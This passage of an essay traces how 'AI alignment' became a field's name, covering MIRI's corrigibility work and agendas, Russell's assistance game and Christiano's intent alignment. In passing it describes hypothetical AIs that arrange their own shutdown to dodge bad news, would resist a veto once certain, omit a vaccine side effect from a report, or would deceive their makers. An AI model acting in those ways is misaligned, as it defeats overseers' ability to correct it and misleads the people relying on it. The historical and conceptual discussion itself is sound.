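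The balance is hard to keep as circumstances change, so Soares and colleagues considered an adjustable payment. When someone presses the button, the machine receives whatever it would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed it. This creates a new problem, because the machine may arrange its own shutdown to avoid bad news. In one example, the machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. But the machine can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the machine values this plan at 10. The payment also gives the machine no reason to make sure that other machines it builds will obey the button. Soares and colleagues did not find a solution.

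All this is now called AI alignment, but the workshop text never uses the word "alignment". "Aligned" occurs twice, both times as an ordinary adjective. Soares and colleagues first describe a machine that looks for ways around penalties for deception and say its interests "aren't aligned with the programmers'". Later they write that an ideal system would be "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations". They don't define the word or use it to name a problem, so the paper does not pass the test for naming.

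An earlier draft is unlikely to support the claim. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the announcement of 18 October, described corrigibility as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research" and credited the work to MIRI's "Friendly AI research team". According to Bensinger, MIRI's draft agenda also still used "Friendly AI" five days later. If the October text introduced "AI alignment problem", MIRI did not use its new term when announcing the paper and then removed it before the workshop, in the same months that it was adopting "aligned" everywhere else.

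Yudkowsky and Soares may have been thinking of a different paper. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), whose full title begins "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", came out about two months after "Corrigibility", and Soares was its lead author. Its introduction, as quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, refers to the future design of "aligned smarter-than-human systems". The LessWrong participant who remarked on MIRI's earlier, offhand uses of "aligned" named this agenda as the first MIRI paper to use the term. With publication dates so close and some authors in common, the two papers would be easy to confuse after a decade.

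Even if the claim were correct, it would be about the term "AI alignment problem", not "value alignment problem". It would still have mattered to Bensinger's story, because a MIRI paper that used "AI alignment problem" in October 2014 might have come before any suggestion from Russell. If that is why Soares doubted Bensinger's account, the published text of "Corrigibility" is evidence against Soares's memory rather than Bensinger's.

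## How "alignment" became the name of the field

By 2014 MIRI had called its subject "Friendly AI" for 13 years, and its staff had come to think the name was misleading. They meant it to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI systems safe, but according to Bensinger, "Friendliness" made the problem sound like value loading alone, and MIRI wanted a more neutral word. It chose "alignment" rather than "value alignment" so that people wouldn't mistake value learning for the whole problem.

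Bensinger gave these reasons years later, but MIRI's research agenda from the time supports them. MIRI announced the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In it, Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Only the second question is about values. Value learning is one of six research topics and takes up about a page, while the four topics under the first question take up about six pages.

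One of those four topics, which Soares and Fallenstein call ontology identification, shows another way a machine could go wrong. Suppose a machine's goal is to have as much diamond as possible, and its designers define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms. If the machine later models the world in terms of quantum physics, it needs some way to find the atoms, and so the diamond, in its new model. A machine that gets this wrong will miss its goal, even if its designers stated the goal perfectly and human values are easy to describe.

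The agenda calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This definition concerns what the machine pursues, not the results, so a hostile machine in a sealed room would not be aligned, however little harm it did. A later version, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, renamed the section "The Value Learning Problem" to "Value Specification", so MIRI was still moving away from the older vocabulary.

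### What changed in 2016

In July 2016 MIRI published a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which used "aligned" differently from the first. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how to ensure that the behaviour of learning systems is "aligned with the interests of the operators". This wording refers to behaviour instead of goals, and to the interests of whoever runs the system, which may differ from humanity's.

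The second change let MIRI include methods that work even when a machine's objective is wrong. One of the agenda's eight topics is impact measures, which would penalize a machine for changing the world more than its task requires. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of an AI that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its makers would be happy for it to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not for it to fill the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. An impact penalty might rule out the laboratories without anyone having to list everything people value about the biosphere.

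Such penalties are hard to get right. In a talk at Stanford two months earlier, Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible might make sure the patients died anyway, to keep the death statistics unchanged.

Bensinger attributes the new meaning to a change in MIRI's plans. MIRI had hoped for an AI that would work out what everyone would want on reflection and combine those wishes fairly, an idea Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. It came to think that AI was advancing too fast for anyone to settle the details in time, and turned to the easier problem of getting an AI to do a few limited tasks safely. The standard example was producing two strawberries identical at the cellular level without doing anything weird or disruptive. Bensinger's account did not quite match Soares's memory, but the shift from "beneficial goals" to "the interests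 of the operators" appears in the two agendas.

### The rocket and the bridge

An Arbital page gives a different reason for choosing "alignment". The word suggests pointing an AI in a direction, as one has to point a rocket after building it. Yudkowsky began the page in March 2015 and last updated it in January 2017, so the rocket comparison could date from any time in that period.

The rocket analogy also explains Arbital's objection to "control problem", which suggests a rocket already heading the wrong way. Arbital objects to "AI safety" because it makes safety sound like an extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because staying up is part of what a bridge is for. Russell had made much the same point in the Edge essay when he compared alignment to containment in fusion research.

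The rocket image does not fit Arbital's own definition of AI alignment very well, because that definition requires good outcomes and someone can aim a rocket perfectly at the wrong city. It fits the 2016 wording better, since the operators choose the target. The same page lists value alignment as one of seven recommended design principles, alongside corrigibility and transparency, which is consistent with MIRI's reason for dropping "value" from the field's name.

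### Russell's formal version

Russell kept the word "value" and helped give the problem a mathematical form, the game between a human and a robot in the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. At each step both players choose an action, the world changes, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human cares about. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot knows the formula but starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. Both try to maximize the expected total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

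In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a person who acts as if unobserved, but in the game, the human may do better by teaching the robot. Suppose a gardener values each rose at θ points and each cabbage at 1 − θ, and the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The gardener plants two plants, and then the robot plants either ten of one kind or six of each. If θ is 0.48, the gardener slightly prefers cabbages, and planting two of them is worth 1.04 points, compared with 1 for one of each.

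A robot that assumes the gardener planted two cabbages because they were worth the most concludes that θ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average. It plants ten more cabbages, which are worth 5.2 to the gardener. If the gardener plants one of each instead, a robot that understands the game infers that θ is near 0.5 and plants six of each, worth 6. The gardener loses 0.04 points on the first planting and gains 0.8 on the second.

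The robot's uncertainty also gives it a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it assigns a plan an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of 4. If the owner knows the plan's true worth and can veto it, the expected value rises to 8.

But this reason disappears as the robot learns. If it becomes certain that the plan is worth 10, a veto can only lower its score, even if that certainty comes from a mistaken model of the owner. Arbital's list of open problems includes "fully updated deference", the problem of keeping a machine correctable after it has learned all it can.

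The game also leaves out part of what worried Russell in 2014. The human in the game knows θ exactly, although Russell had written that human values are very difficult to pin down, and there is only one human, while he had written about the human race. The game's main advantage over a fixed objective is that the robot treats its first guess about θ as provisional.

### Russell's later terms

Russell later moved away from "value alignment" as his main term. The LessWrong commenter who raised the 2002 paper listed his later choices as "robustly beneficial AI", "provably beneficial AI" and finally "the problem of control", which is in the subtitle of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. That order is only approximate, because "robust and beneficial" was already in the title of the January 2015 research agenda, and "the problem of control" was on his undated slides next to "value alignment". "Provably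 beneficial" keeps the first word of the Edge essay's "provably aligned" but replaces "aligned".

The last choice fits poorly with Bensinger's account, in which Russell and MIRI both disliked "the control problem" in 2014. Russell may have changed his mind, or Bensinger may have attributed MIRI's dislike to him.

"Alignment" was arguably never an ideal word for what Russell wanted. It suggests a machine that wants the same things as its owner, but his domestic robot was supposed to learn that its owner wants coffee without wanting any itself. There is no evidence that he changed terms for this reason. His only known recent remark about the name is the second-hand denial that he coined it, and it doesn't include his opinion of the name.

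### How the name spread

In May 2016 Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford titled "The AI Alignment Problem: Why It's Hard, And Where To Start". It dealt with machines that go too far in filling a cauldron or resist the use of a suspend button, and the announcement called the subject a "relatively new field". By April 2017, in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) was presenting his Google talk as an introduction to "the subfield of alignment research in AI". He explained the main worry by quoting Russell's Edge essay at length.

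Paul Christiano, a researcher who was not on MIRI's staff, was slower to adopt the word. On 2 February 2016, a wiki page he edited was still called *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. That November, his *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (Christiano, 2016) treated the three terms as increasingly specific. Safety was the broadest, control meant getting AI systems to try to do the right thing, and value alignment meant building systems that share human preferences.

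Christiano probably renamed his blog "AI Alignment" in 2017 or early 2018. He wrote in 2018 that he had switched to the term "AI alignment" in 2017, after an email discussion with several people from MIRI in which Bensinger suggested it and objected to "control". A bibliography gives the blog's name in November 2016 as "AI Alignment", but this is weaker evidence because bibliographies often use a blog's current name for its old posts.

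In 2018 the name spread to publications widely read in the field. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Russell's Berkeley centre, started the *Alignment Newsletter* in April, and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, followed in July. In November a group at DeepMind proposed a research programme on "the agent alignment problem", which they defined as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions.

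At OpenAI, "alignment" became part of a team's name. Christiano joined OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to his website and Filan's (2021) introduction to a podcast interview with him.

The LessWrong commenter also notes that Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, and that Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October. By 2021, a doctoral student had written in a thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on reducing existential risk from AI, but that "AI Alignment" had become more popular. The student, later a founding research director at the UK government's AI safety institute, quotes the thesis in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*.

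The success of language models then brought the word into use well beyond people who worried about extinction. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, by the same writer, explains this with GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 predicted text and did not follow instructions. Someone who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a list of other fruits with their translations and let the model continue it. The model could already translate, and alignment techniques let people get a translation just by asking. Many researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want. The writer also describes meeting a researcher who said they worked on alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

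By July 2025 AAAI was inviting papers for a special track on AI alignment at its 2026 conference, according to an announcement that Language Log reproduced. "Value alignment and reward modeling" is one of the track's eight topics, which also include interpretability, robustness to misuse, governance and the control of superintelligence. AAAI had published Shapiro and Shachter's paper on user-agent value alignment 23 years earlier.

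Simple word counts don't show the adoption of "alignment" in AI because the word has so many other uses. Language Log's rough count of Google results for "alignment" fell from 1.22 million for 2010–2014 to 967,000 for 2020–2024, while the count for the ordinary word "results" more than doubled.

### What the name came to mean

Christiano's April 2018 definition is the clearest alternative to MIRI's. It counts an AI as aligned with its operator, H, if the AI "is trying to do what H wants it to do". People now call this intent alignment. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges, because it is trying to do what H wants and is only mistaken about what that is. The definition doesn't cover what H ought to want.

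"Alignment" is thus used in at least three senses. Russell uses it to describe a machine whose objective is to satisfy human preferences and which defers to people because it is unsure what those preferences are. On Arbital, it refers to achieving good outcomes by whatever technical means. Christiano uses it to refer to what the machine is trying to do for its operator.

Suppose a drug company asks an AI to design a vaccine quickly and to leave an awkward side effect out of the report. If the AI does both because it is trying to do what the company wants, it is aligned with the company in Christiano's sense. It does not meet Russell's standard in the Edge essay, which was alignment with the values of the human race, because patients would want to know about the side effect. If the vaccine injures people, the AI also fails Arbital's test.

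Now suppose another AI would gladly kill its makers, but they have kept it so ignorant of human psychology that it can't think of a way to deceive them. It designs a safe vaccine because cooperating is the only way for it to get anything it wants. The outcome is good, but the machine is not aligned in Russell's sense or Christiano's. Bensinger calls limiting a hostile AI in this way "a pretty central example of alignment research", though not a kind he is optimistic about.

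Christiano thinks Arbital's definition is much too broad. Almost everyone who works on AI believes that their work improves outcomes, so the definition would cover AI ethics and even research on making AI more capable. Bensinger replies that researchers need a word for the result they want, since a neater technical goal may not achieve it. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's narrower definition excludes some urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. Christiano conceded that it is bad to use a definition to settle which research matters most.

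Both sides have appealed to MIRI's earlier usage. Dai argued that the broad meaning came first and should have priority. Christiano pointed to the December 2014 agenda, whose phrase "reliably pursues beneficial goals" he considered basically the same as his own definition. The wording supports Christiano more than Dai, because the agenda defines "aligned" by what the machine pursues. But beneficial goals can differ from an operator's wishes, as the vaccine company shows. Bensinger stated that MIRI's conception of the problem included boxing, but this is also hard to find in the agenda's definition. Elsewhere he has said that he would not necessarily count work on isolating an AI from networks as alignment research.

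Even "intent alignment" has since become less precise. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* uses it for an AI that "behaves as intended", which would exclude the assistant with the apples. The same post complains that companies that call a model aligned mean only that it seems aligned to them, and that nobody has a reliable way to check.

### Whether the name descends from MIRI

The LessWrong commenter concluded that "pretty much every contemporary use" of "AI alignment" descends "at least partially" from MIRI. The best evidence for this is Christiano's switch to the term. He described the switch within about a year of making it, named the person who had suggested the term, and later ran an alignment team at OpenAI. This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between two texts, although it does not establish who named the team.

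The evidence from DeepMind is weaker. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) lists three MIRI papers among the work it builds on, but it also lists the research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. DeepMind's researchers could have taken the word "alignment" from either source.

MIRI's use of the name also owes something to Russell, regardless of what he may have suggested in private. Taylor and colleagues took the two difficulties in the Edge essay as the starting point for their agenda and matched each to a kind of research. Christiano, the clearest case of someone who got the name from MIRI, thought Russell had originally chosen the word. So even where the name came through MIRI, it may well have originated with Russell.

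The commenter's claim is therefore reasonable for "AI alignment" as the name of a research field, partly because "at least partially" makes it a weak claim. It does not extend to "value alignment", which Shapiro and Shachter used when MIRI was two years old and still called its subject Friendly AI. Russell's group used the phrase for their game in 2016, after MIRI had deliberately dropped "value".
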